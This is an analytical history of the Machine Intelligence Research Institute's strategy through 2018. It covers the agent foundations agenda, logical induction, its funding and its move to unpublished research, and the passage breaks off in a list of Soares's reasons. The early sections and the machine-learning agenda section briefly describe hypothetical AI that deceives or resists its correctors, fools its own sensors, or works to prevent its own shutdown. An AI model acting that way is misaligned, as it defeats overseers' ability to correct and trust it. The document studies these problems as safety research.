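# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went from unpublished alignment research to public advocacy

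## What MIRI was and what it believed before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and was among the first groups to work on keeping smarter-than-human artificial intelligence under human direction. In the mid-2010s its researchers did mathematics and published it. Between 2017 and 2024 MIRI began a private research programme, stopped publishing most of its results, said that the programme had largely failed, and then put policy and public communication ahead of research, hoping to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Growing pessimism does not explain some of these steps well.

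The central problem in its work is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave the example of a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. It might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because the people who set the goal assumed "without doing anything bad" but never specified it. They argued that more intelligence would not fix this, since a system can understand what its designers meant and still have no motive to act on it. Such a system would by default have incentives to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any goal, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

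Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and timelines are estimates of how long it will take to build. Soares and Fallenstein did not commit to a timeline. They wanted research that would help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". They also wanted it to be tractable, meaning that the problems were concrete and allowed immediate progress. In a wider sense, tractability is how far a given amount of work will advance a problem in the time available, and this sense matters more for what came later. A mathematician may be able to start on a problem this afternoon and still need thirty years to finish it, a difference that someone with no view on timelines can overlook.

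### From hastening AI to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gradually came to think this was false, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which he called the problem of "Friendly AI". Its tax filings already gave its purpose in 2000 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

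From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built a community. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality from which the institute drew many of its recruits. It then gave up most of this work. Singularity University bought the Summit, its rationality training moved to a separate organisation, and in January 2013 the institute took its present name. That April it announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards mathematics.

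The post is unusually explicit about what else MIRI could have done. More outreach had uncertain value, and more prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it. Expository writing had been useful, but there was already plenty of it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence was forthcoming. Good research on strategy, meaning how AI would develop and which interventions would help, was valuable, but few people could do it and academics tended to ignore it. Philosophical questions, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them clearly. Outside experts could engage more easily with mathematical problems. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of one MIRI result within hours of its being posted.

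Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, gave further reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a discussion with a grant-maker that later became one of MIRI's main funders. He thought that someone had to start making technical progress and that no one else would. He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute produced about as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all earlier years combined.

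An organisation can usually find a belief to fit a decision it has already taken. Three checks guard against accepting the fit too easily, in 2013 and at every later change of course:

1. Had MIRI stated the belief before it took the decision?
2. Given that belief, does the choice beat the alternatives MIRI itself named?
3. Did anything else MIRI believed pull the other way?

MIRI's 2013 decision to focus on mathematical research was fairly well justified. MIRI had believed for about ten years that a smarter-than-human AI would not be benign by default. However, it published its specific claims about outreach and academic attention together with the decision, after three months of planning, so an outsider cannot tell whether those claims led to the decision or followed it. Mathematics cost less than the alternatives (MIRI put a small workshop at about $5,000), and fewer other people were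 working on it. The case for its importance was weaker, because a problem's appeal to mathematicians is no evidence that solving it would make AI safer. MIRI also valued strategic research enough to keep one researcher, Carl Shulman, working on it for nearly the whole year.

### Agent Foundations

MIRI gave the mathematics a formal programme in December 2014, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the paper by Soares and Fallenstein along with six supporting papers. In 2016 MIRI renamed the programme Agent Foundations. The team, which lasted until 2024, came to be known by the same name. The programme's subject is how an idealised reasoner should think, decide and trust its successors.

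Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to explain why they studied an idealised reasoner that nobody can build. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards. The full tree is far too large to build, but a programmer who lacks the idea of it cannot say what a practical chess program is approximating, or why a given shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody had yet done for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess, and that where mistakes could be catastrophic, the theory had to be worked out before the machine was built.

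MIRI's researchers picked problems that few others were studying, that no one could safely hand over to an AI, and that would help people build aligned systems in particular. They acknowledged that a good theory of reasoning might make it easier to build powerful AI of any sort, and so might also advance capabilities research, the work that makes systems more powerful rather than safer. They judged that the benefit to alignment would be much larger, and they published. The concern was therefore in print four years before MIRI changed its mind about publishing.

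MIRI's best-known result answered one of the open questions. The others included how an agent should model a world that it is part of, how to evaluate an action that the agent will not take, and how to build a system that does not resist correction.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked readers of a mathematics blog what the 10^100th digit of π is. A sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, even though the digit is not random and anyone with enough computing time could work it out.

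Ordinary probability theory does not allow the sensible answer. By its laws, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Suppose φ, the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because every statement implies a mathematical truth, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence of everything it knows. No real reasoner has done so, and Soares and Fallenstein had pointed out that a machine working out the effects of a plan, or of running a piece of software, would be in the same position nearly all the time.

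Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced the law with a market. A slow process produces theorems day by day. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price, P_n(φ), for a share in the sentence φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders, which are programs that read the prices and place orders, bet against this market. Each must run in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time grows at a manageable rate.

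Let T_i be a trader's order on day i, and let W be any assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved by day n. The value of the trader's holdings is W(T_1 + … + T_n). The trader exploits the market if, over all n and all such W, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market. This weakens an older requirement, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to justify the ordinary laws of probability, that no bookmaker, however much computing power he has, can sell the reasoner a set of bets that is sure to lose.

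The digits of π illustrate the criterion. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" keeps dipping to 6 cents as n grows, and a trader buys at each dip. About one share in ten pays out a dollar, so the trader spends 6 cents a share and gets back 10 on average. If it never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, its possible loss stays small while its profit grows without limit. The criterion rules that out, so the dips must eventually stop. A similar argument, with the trader selling instead of buying, rules out prices that stay too high, so the price tends to 10 cents. The proof assumes that no quick method predicts the digits better than chance, which mathematicians believe but have not proved.

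The central theorem is that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Oscar Cunningham summarized the proof idea in a comment under Yuan's post. The proof combines all the polynomial-time traders, suitably weighted, into one super-trader that can exploit any prices that one of them can. Each trader must change its orders gradually as prices move, so none can jump from buying to selling at exactly 60 cents. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that on each day some set of prices leaves the super-trader with no bet worth making, and the algorithm finds and posts those prices.

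Under this criterion, the prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of conjectures that all turn out to be true, the prices of new ones rise towards $1 well before the proofs arrive. The algorithm can price sentences about its own prices. For "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", the prices settle extremely close to 50 cents, moving above and below it in a pattern that no fast program can predict. The algorithm also comes to rely on its future prices over its current ones. MIRI cared about this last property because it wanted to know how a system could have grounds to trust a more capable successor, and results going back to Gödel block the obvious approach in formal logic. The property is only part of an answer, and Garrabrant and colleagues thought the subject needed its own paper.

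Scott Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it does not choose which claims to evaluate, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long. MIRI still counted it as progress. In the blog post announcing the result, *New paper* (2016), MIRI wrote that the researchers had earlier found simple methods for spotting patterns in what is provable and others for spotting statistical patterns, but the two kinds had seemed incompatible. Garrabrant then found a single method that did both. MIRI compared it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but which inspired techniques that work well in practice. MIRI also hoped the work would lead to better models of fallible people, so that an AI learning preferences from behaviour would not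 conclude from a losing chess move that the player wanted to lose.

Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's recent work in 2016 and was unenthusiastic. Its technical advisers and eight academics reviewed the work, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours on the agenda. It compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year. The review only partly covered logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up. The following year a leading machine-learning researcher reviewed that result very favourably. Open Philanthropy then granted $3.75 million over three years, though its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records that most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. The usefulness of MIRI's work for alignment remained in dispute.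 The advisers had largely agreed in 2016 that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

### A second agenda for machine learning

MIRI had begun planning for something like that case before the review appeared. In May 2016 it announced that three of its researchers, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend at least the next year mostly on a new question: what if techniques like those of machine learning at the time succeed in creating AGI (MIRI, 2016)? *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems under two headings, giving a system the right objective and limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong.

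MIRI illustrated some of its research problems with everyday examples. If every training photograph of a tank shows a cloudy day, and every photograph without one shows a sunny day, a classifier should flag a tank in sunshine as ambiguous and ask how to classify it. A machine that has learned from 100 burritos should make more like them, not tiny ones because they are cheaper. A system told to put a strawberry in the room should not be able to succeed by fooling its own camera, and one told to build a house should not pull down the neighbours' houses for materials. Other problems were how to make a system stop once it has done well enough, and how to remove its incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

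MIRI now had two research programmes. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the July post that introduced the full agenda, explained that the new programme was meant to help more if advanced AI came relatively soon and descended fairly directly from current methods, while Agent Foundations assumed nothing about when or how it would come. MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on each. The post also distinguished both programmes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research proposal led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. That proposal began with the long-term problems that were easiest to study in existing systems, whereas Agent Foundations began with the ones people understood least.

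The split makes sense as a response to uncertain timelines, which MIRI had acknowledged in print in 2014. The announcement added a new view, that recent progress in deep learning made it worth preparing for the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. But MIRI still held that alignment would be much harder without a basic formal theory of reasoning, which was a reason to hesitate before committing half its research effort to machine learning systems that lack one. Dividing the time equally let MIRI avoid choosing between the two beliefs, which was workable as long as it had no firm estimate of how many years were left. It revised its timelines in 2017.

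In the summer of 2016, MIRI still planned to share its work. It listed its priorities as technical progress, a larger team and stronger ties to other researchers, and it had a backlog of results that it wanted to write up for them. Nate Soares, the executive director, had been privately recording forecasts of how far each line of research would get in a year, and he promised to make them public from 2017.

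## 2017: shorter timelines and the first private research

In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* included the forecasts Soares had promised. More importantly, it reported that MIRI's senior staff had reconsidered their timelines and now thought early AGI more likely than before.

MIRI offered four pieces of evidence and called the list far from exhaustive. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably go into it. AGI was attracting scholarly attention and was the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI research group. Groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best.

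Money, talent and interest affect how much effort goes into AI, but only AlphaGo bears on how hard the problem is. In MIRI's view, DeepMind had scaled up existing techniques without a large conceptual advance and met few obstacles, on a task that people find difficult and that depends heavily on recognising patterns. If so, matching human performance in other domains might take fewer new ideas than MIRI had supposed.

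MIRI's researchers had reached no consensus on timelines, but on average they put moderately more weight on AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by then. MIRI published no percentages, so an outsider cannot tell whether "moderately" meant five percentage points or twenty.

MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, and relations with existing ones would matter more. It therefore aimed its outreach at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and it was already working on a joint project with DeepMind. It also expected shorter timelines to change which research could be useful in time and to make AGI more likely to share features with the machine learning of the day. MIRI had already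 been moving in both directions for various reasons, and now meant to move faster. Soares passed much of the management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, so that he could spend more time on research.

### Private work, for the time being

MIRI had done some unpublished research before, but in April it announced that such research would make up a larger part of its work that year. Its researchers wanted to work on some "very preliminary and exploratory" safety ideas, and they could not tell how much those ideas might also help someone build AGI. MIRI said it would keep this work private "at least through late 2017".

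MIRI gave two reasons for keeping the research private. Publishing might bring AGI slightly closer, which would leave less time for alignment. Privacy would also help researchers concentrate, because they wouldn't have to weigh the dangers of releasing each new result. MIRI also mentioned the time it takes to write up results, but conceded that the benefits of writing and of the resulting papers often justify that time.

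Soares and Fallenstein had seen the same danger in 2014 and published anyway, because they expected their mathematics to help alignment much more than capabilities. MIRI did not withdraw that judgement in 2017 and kept publishing the mathematics, but it did not yet know whether the new ideas would also help alignment more than capabilities. Holding results back for a while is a sensible response to that uncertainty, particularly with a date for review. MIRI promised to reconsider in the autumn how much exploratory work to do and whether to make any of it public.

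The argument from attention has no such end date. Researchers can think more freely if they never have to consider publication, whatever they learn about the risks. A reader in April 2017 might have noticed that one of the two reasons for the temporary measure would still apply when it ended. In 2018, MIRI made non-publication its default.

### What Soares expected of the public research

Soares scored each area of the public research on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"). Each score reflected the largest single result in that area, so ten modest results counted the same as one.

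| Research area | Question | 2015 result (forecast) | 2016 result (forecast) | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How should a reasoner handle unproved claims, and learn about a world that contains it? | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | How should it evaluate actions, including those it will not take? | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How can it trust a successor more capable than itself? | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
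| Error tolerance | How can a system stay safe when its designers have made mistakes? | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | How can designers give it the right objective? | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

Five of Soares's ten earlier forecasts were exactly right. In the other five, he underestimated progress on abstract theory (logical uncertainty in 2015 and Vingean reflection in 2016) and overestimated progress on error tolerance in both years and value specification in 2016. MIRI classed most of its machine-learning agenda under error tolerance or value specification.

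The scores are weaker evidence about tractability than they look. Soares was grading his own organisation, and each forecast combined how easy he thought an area was with how many hours MIRI planned to spend on it, so a 1 could mean a hard problem or too few staff. The scale also doesn't measure how much of a problem remains, and MIRI had just decided that it might have less time for the remaining work than it had thought. Logical uncertainty got its 5 in the year of logical induction, an algorithm too inefficient for anyone to use.

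### Acting without an alarm

A moderate shift in an estimate without numbers is a weak reason to change a research programme. In October, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that anyone who waits for stronger evidence will wait too long. He was replying to people who thought AGI was too distant for useful alignment work and who proposed, in effect, to start when it was nearer. MIRI later referred donors to the essay and the April update for its new views.

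Yudkowsky began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky inferred that people in groups hold back for fear of looking foolish. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people can leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that there would be plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but no signal that would make it socially safe to act on them.

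Yudkowsky cited historical experts who did not realize how close they were to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction; three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky granted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but he argued that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

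Experts also tend to judge the difficulty of a task by their present tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists ventured answers: a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. A recent result on the schemas had been between 50 and 60%, and within months a paper reported 70%.

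One of Yudkowsky's examples is weaker. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, those asked when every occupation could be automated gave a typical answer of 121 years, while those asked when machines would beat people at every task gave 44. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the respondents had no real forecast to report. A commenter replied that the first group had already dated a series of ever harder occupations, and may have given a later date for the last question to stay consistent. The commenter still thought the respondents could not have reflected on it for long.

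The essay makes a good case for starting alignment research early but gives less support to MIRI's particular choices in 2017. Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would begin preparing today. The comparison assumes a known arrival date, but Yudkowsky himself thought people can rarely forecast a technology with confidence more than a year or two ahead. Without a date, it is much harder to say which preparations deserve most of the money.

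He thought evidence was still useful despite the uncertainty. Deep Blue's win in 1997 had mostly shown that chess can be won with specialised methods, but AlphaGo looked to him like fairly general techniques applied to one game, and he revised his views significantly. He still declined to say whether AlphaGo meant that AGI was ten years away. A wide range of possible dates can shift earlier without narrowing, and an institute that believes in such a range has reason to keep some work going for the early dates and some for the late ones. MIRI had done roughly that with its even split in 2016.

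### Reasoning backwards from a good future

In a December appeal for donations, MIRI (2017) explained how it thought AI might turn out well. It started from a good long-run future and worked backward, asking at each step for the most likely way to get there, until it reached something people could do now.

Nobody can yet say with much confidence what the best long-run future is, and anyone who rushed to lock in their own idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to improve its judgement and knowledge. Someone must first end the period of acute risk, in which AGI could cause a catastrophe and every decision has to be made in a hurry. Ending it would take a powerful technology. MIRI thought that several future technologies might work, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to use AGI to develop it.

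MIRI had in mind a task-based AGI, whose operators would give it a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering, enough to end the danger. It would be a "minimal aligned AGI", with no more capability than those jobs required, because MIRI expected every added capability to make alignment harder. (Rob Bensinger of MIRI added a note that "minimal" applied to the capabilities and not to the effort spent on alignment.) A project building it would need a long enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety, as well as tight security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and the ability to keep its research closed.

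The developer would also have to understand its own system well enough to explain what all the AGI-level computation inside was doing. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact without delays of several years, so it thought the leading developers had to steer early towards designs that are comparatively easy to understand and align.

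MIRI's research was meant to inform that last step, the choice of design. Its researchers studied gaps in existing theories of reasoning and decision-making. They hoped to become less confused about which approaches could be aligned, and to share what they learned with leading developers.

MIRI's main scenario for success therefore required somebody to build an aligned AGI. MIRI did not propose to build one itself, and it believed that no existing project met all its conditions. The scenario did not involve stopping everyone from building AGI, although MIRI thought that less likely paths to a good outcome also deserved some of the world's resources. The reasoning shows where help would matter if things went well, but leaves open how likely that was. It also made MIRI dependent on other developers, since a sound theory of alignable designs would achieve little if the leading developer had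 no time or no wish to use it.

### Staff and money

The machine-learning agenda was dormant by then. Of the three researchers MIRI had assigned to it in 2016, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and Andrew Critch was on leave. According to Timelines, MIRI announced on July 4 that it would therefore do relatively little work on the agenda over the next year. Taylor, who later wrote about secrecy at MIRI, had led the agenda and thought its problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but they lacked the strong sense that a solution must exist, which had guided the work on logical uncertainty. She said she had mostly worked on other things.

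MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported the two departures, but also that Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff had joined the research staff full-time. MIRI had hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff from Google in the spring (MIRI, 2017). It was also looking for software engineers, at first to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. By December it had hired Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at a search startup. It also brought in Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the biotech company Recursion Pharmaceuticals, to advise on the engineering programme (MIRI, 2017).

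MIRI now planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them engineers. It reasoned that good engineers are easier to find than theorists who can work independently. It expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. The 2017 figure was below the $2.1–2.5 million it had forecast in April, because staff turnover had kept the team smaller than planned. MIRI warned donors that most of the experiments would fail.

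An investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million around the middle of 2017, its largest donation up to then. In October, Open Philanthropy granted it $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI had conservatively estimated it could use, and the grant depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoids paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation does not rely on it too heavily. MIRI's December appeal brought in $2.5 million from 358 donors, including expected matching funds, which was twice its highest target.

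Open Philanthropy increased its grant partly because of the favourable review of logical induction and partly for a more practical reason. It had by now made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over everyone else's. It remained sceptical, but thought there was now a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It made the grant on the strength of published theory, but some of MIRI's next work would be unpublished and more practical. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also hoped that MIRI's research would improve because some of its staff were turning to machine learning, but that agenda had stalled three months before the larger grant.

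### Why shorter timelines led away from existing machine learning

MIRI had meant the machine-learning agenda for an early AGI built much like existing systems, a case that someone answering questions in the 2016 discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* called relatively pessimistic. In its April update, MIRI judged that case more likely, which seemed to be a reason to continue the agenda, but by July it had nearly stopped working on it.

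The departures explain the change in the summer, but not why MIRI did not propose to restaff the agenda in December, when it had money for ten more people. Poor progress is a better explanation, and Soares had recorded it in his scores before the newsletter announced any departures. MIRI's reasoning in December provides another. If developers must understand a system thoroughly before they can align it, and cannot gain that understanding of most designs after the fact, then making existing kinds of systems somewhat safer does not lead to alignment. A shorter deadline then makes it more urgent to find a different kind of system. MIRI did not invent this belief to excuse the change, since it had held a version of it since at least 2016, when it wrote that alignment would be much harder without a basic theory of reasoning.

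Shorter timelines, however, weaken the case for seeking a better design, because they leave less time to invent it, make it competitive with ordinary machine learning and persuade the leading developers to adopt it before one of them builds AGI by the usual route. MIRI had itself said that an early AGI would probably resemble present-day machine learning, in which case the search for an alternative would have failed or come too late. MIRI's choice was better than reviving the machine-learning agenda only if that agenda had almost no chance of success. Slow progress by three researchers, one of whom was mostly doing something else, is not enough to show that.

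MIRI had discussed running several research programmes at once as early as 2015, when it could not yet support a larger team. New timelines may have influenced what the engineers it hired would work on, but MIRI had already wanted to expand and now had the money to do so.

The fear of speeding up AI, on record since 2014, is a stronger reason to keep research private when less time is left. But MIRI's plan depended on leading developers changing their approach, and they could not act on results that MIRI kept from them. A nine-month delay would do very little harm to such a plan, but an indefinite one could remove the whole benefit of the research unless MIRI found a way to show developers privately what it had learned.

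## 2018: a new research programme and the decision not to publish it

In 2018 MIRI made the previous year's temporary privacy a standing policy. Soares (2018) explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, published on MIRI's blog on 22 November. Colleagues wrote parts of the post, and Soares endorsed all of it. Most of MIRI's research would now be what it called "nondisclosed-by-default", with results staying inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

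The post also appealed for recruits. Soares thought it "very possible" that, with the right people, MIRI could clear up enough of the confusion around alignment, and pass on what it had learned, before anyone built AGI. He expected secrecy to speed up the work.

### Deconfusion

Soares called the goal of MIRI's research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he could not understand how 8 plus infinity is still infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, you can still pair every item on the new list with one on the old, so the two lists are the same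 size and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. By the age of twenty Soares had learned to think coherently about infinity, though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor, because one person can pass this kind of clarity to another.

Soares thought that a field starts to grow quickly once somebody has made a private intuition precise enough for many researchers to share. For example, Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition that he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, found a mathematical language for it and reduced it to three lines. Archimedes had a similar private grasp of calculus, thousands of years before anyone could teach it.

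Soares saw the same pattern in arguments about AI. In 1998 serious people, including some of his later colleagues, said things about AI risk that sounded confused twenty years later, such as that the economy is already superintelligent, or that we could just unplug the machine. By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Bostrom's book. Soares also believed that machine-learning scientists began to take the danger seriously only after the main people warning about it had clarified their own ideas. AI had also become far more impressive over those twenty years, which may partly explain the change.

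Soares thought alignment was still at Faraday's stage. He could not say precisely what it means to "aim" a powerful system at a task, and he worried that developers could build AGI without knowing this either. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model to guide it. It selected for genes that spread, but it produced people who like ice cream and video games and use birth control. A developer who trains a system for one purpose could likewise end up with a system that pursues another.

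One of Soares's examples shows how basic the confusion was. Deep Blue and AlphaGo would not take over the world however much computing power they had, because they reason only about a board. Soares asked what counts as reasoning about the world. It doesn't require correct physics, since ancient people reasoned well without knowing that physical equations exist. He also asked why a chessboard isn't a small model of reality if a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits is one. He doubted that these were even the right questions, and offered them as a sign that he could not yet name part of the problem.

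Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, as saying that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion, but that with it she thought MIRI had a fighting chance. An outsider has trouble telling which reaction is right. Soares conceded that the evidence for deconfusion consisted mainly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. His historical cases don't help much, because they all ended in success and nobody has counted the researchers, presumably many, whose private intuitions never turned into equations.

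### What MIRI disclosed about the new research

MIRI later called the new programme its 2017-initiated research. It grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda. According to Soares, Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier. The programme's origins therefore predate MIRI's 2017 shift to shorter timelines, though that shift may have hastened it.

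The programme's most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values. The training program measures the error in the network's output, works out which small change to each value would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats the process. This works on almost any task where error can be measured. However, nobody chooses the rules that the finished network follows, and they are very hard to discover.

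Soares wanted something as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but designed from the start to be transparent and alignable. It could be slower, less efficient and harder to deploy. He acknowledged that there were many shallow or foolish ways to attempt this and claimed only that MIRI's own had "a shot". *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) opened a discussion of the post on LessWrong, where Charlie Steiner, an outsider, wondered what such an alternative could look like. He wrote that any model that can recognise cats will be complicated, however it is designed, but that its designers could perhaps divide the complexity into reusable pieces small enough for a person to think about. MIRI did not say publicly in 2018 whether his guess was close.

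MIRI was also looking for parts of cognition that people could readily understand as cognition. Early AI researchers had done this by writing out reasoning as explicit symbols and rules. Soares ruled out a return to that approach, and he did not want to lose touch with the processing that goes on below the level of symbols, as in a neural network. At the same time, MIRI was experimenting with alignment problems that it considered deeper than any that researchers had yet put into software, though Soares did not name them.

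Throughout this work, MIRI used high-level theory to reason about the programs it wrote. Much of the code was in Haskell, a language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions. Before a Haskell program runs, the compiler checks that its parts fit together, for instance that a function meant for numbers never receives text. Type theory, the mathematics behind such checks, can express much stronger conditions, and in some versions a program that passes the check amounts to a proof. Soares promised recruits this kind of clear feedback, since code either type-checks or doesn't. On 28 November MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, who maintains a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on. His libraries were well known before he joined, so they don't show what MIRI was building.

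Until then, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, one who very closely shared the existing staff's taste in problems. The new work required software for testing intuitions and infrastructure for testing them quickly, and good engineers from many backgrounds could build both. Soares also thought that MIRI now knew the research area well enough to employ people whose taste was less close to its own. He wanted people as able as a high-end Google programmer, but did not require a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. MIRI could pay for these hires. In its appeal to donors that month, MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018 and about $4.8 million in 2019. It had earlier predicted spending of $3.5 million for 2019.

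MIRI kept the rest private, so outsiders did not know which algorithms it was studying, what its programs did or whether any experiment had worked. Soares mentioned one concrete by-product of the new work, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He promised a paper on it soon, or at least eventually. He also reported that each line of inquiry kept leading to others and that nobody involved expected the research to stall soon. Some of them hoped it might lead to a way of attacking every basic problem in aligning an AGI for limited tasks. MIRI had its own models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not describe them. Readers could tell that MIRI's staff were enthusiastic, but could not have told if a year had gone badly.

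Soares explained the enthusiasm by arguing that research on these confusions might be tractable at MIRI in 2018 and for a good number of years afterwards. MIRI had done this kind of work before, such as logical induction and its theories of decision-making. Its researchers cared about getting foundations right, and many had trained in physics. Their intuitions about the new work were becoming easier to explain and apply. They were also in contact with a practical field, deep learning, which was producing ideas even for people who did not focus on it.

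MIRI's record is the strongest of these reasons, though Soares was again judging his own organisation, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought much less of the same work in 2016. The success of deep learning is only partly good news, because it also brings AGI closer. Soares also did not estimate how much confusion remained, so his reasons support expecting progress more than expecting to finish in time. But they show that he thought his research was going well, and despair about alignment was not why MIRI stopped publishing.

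### The case for keeping results private

Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
2. Half-confused thoughts would be of little use to a wider audience.
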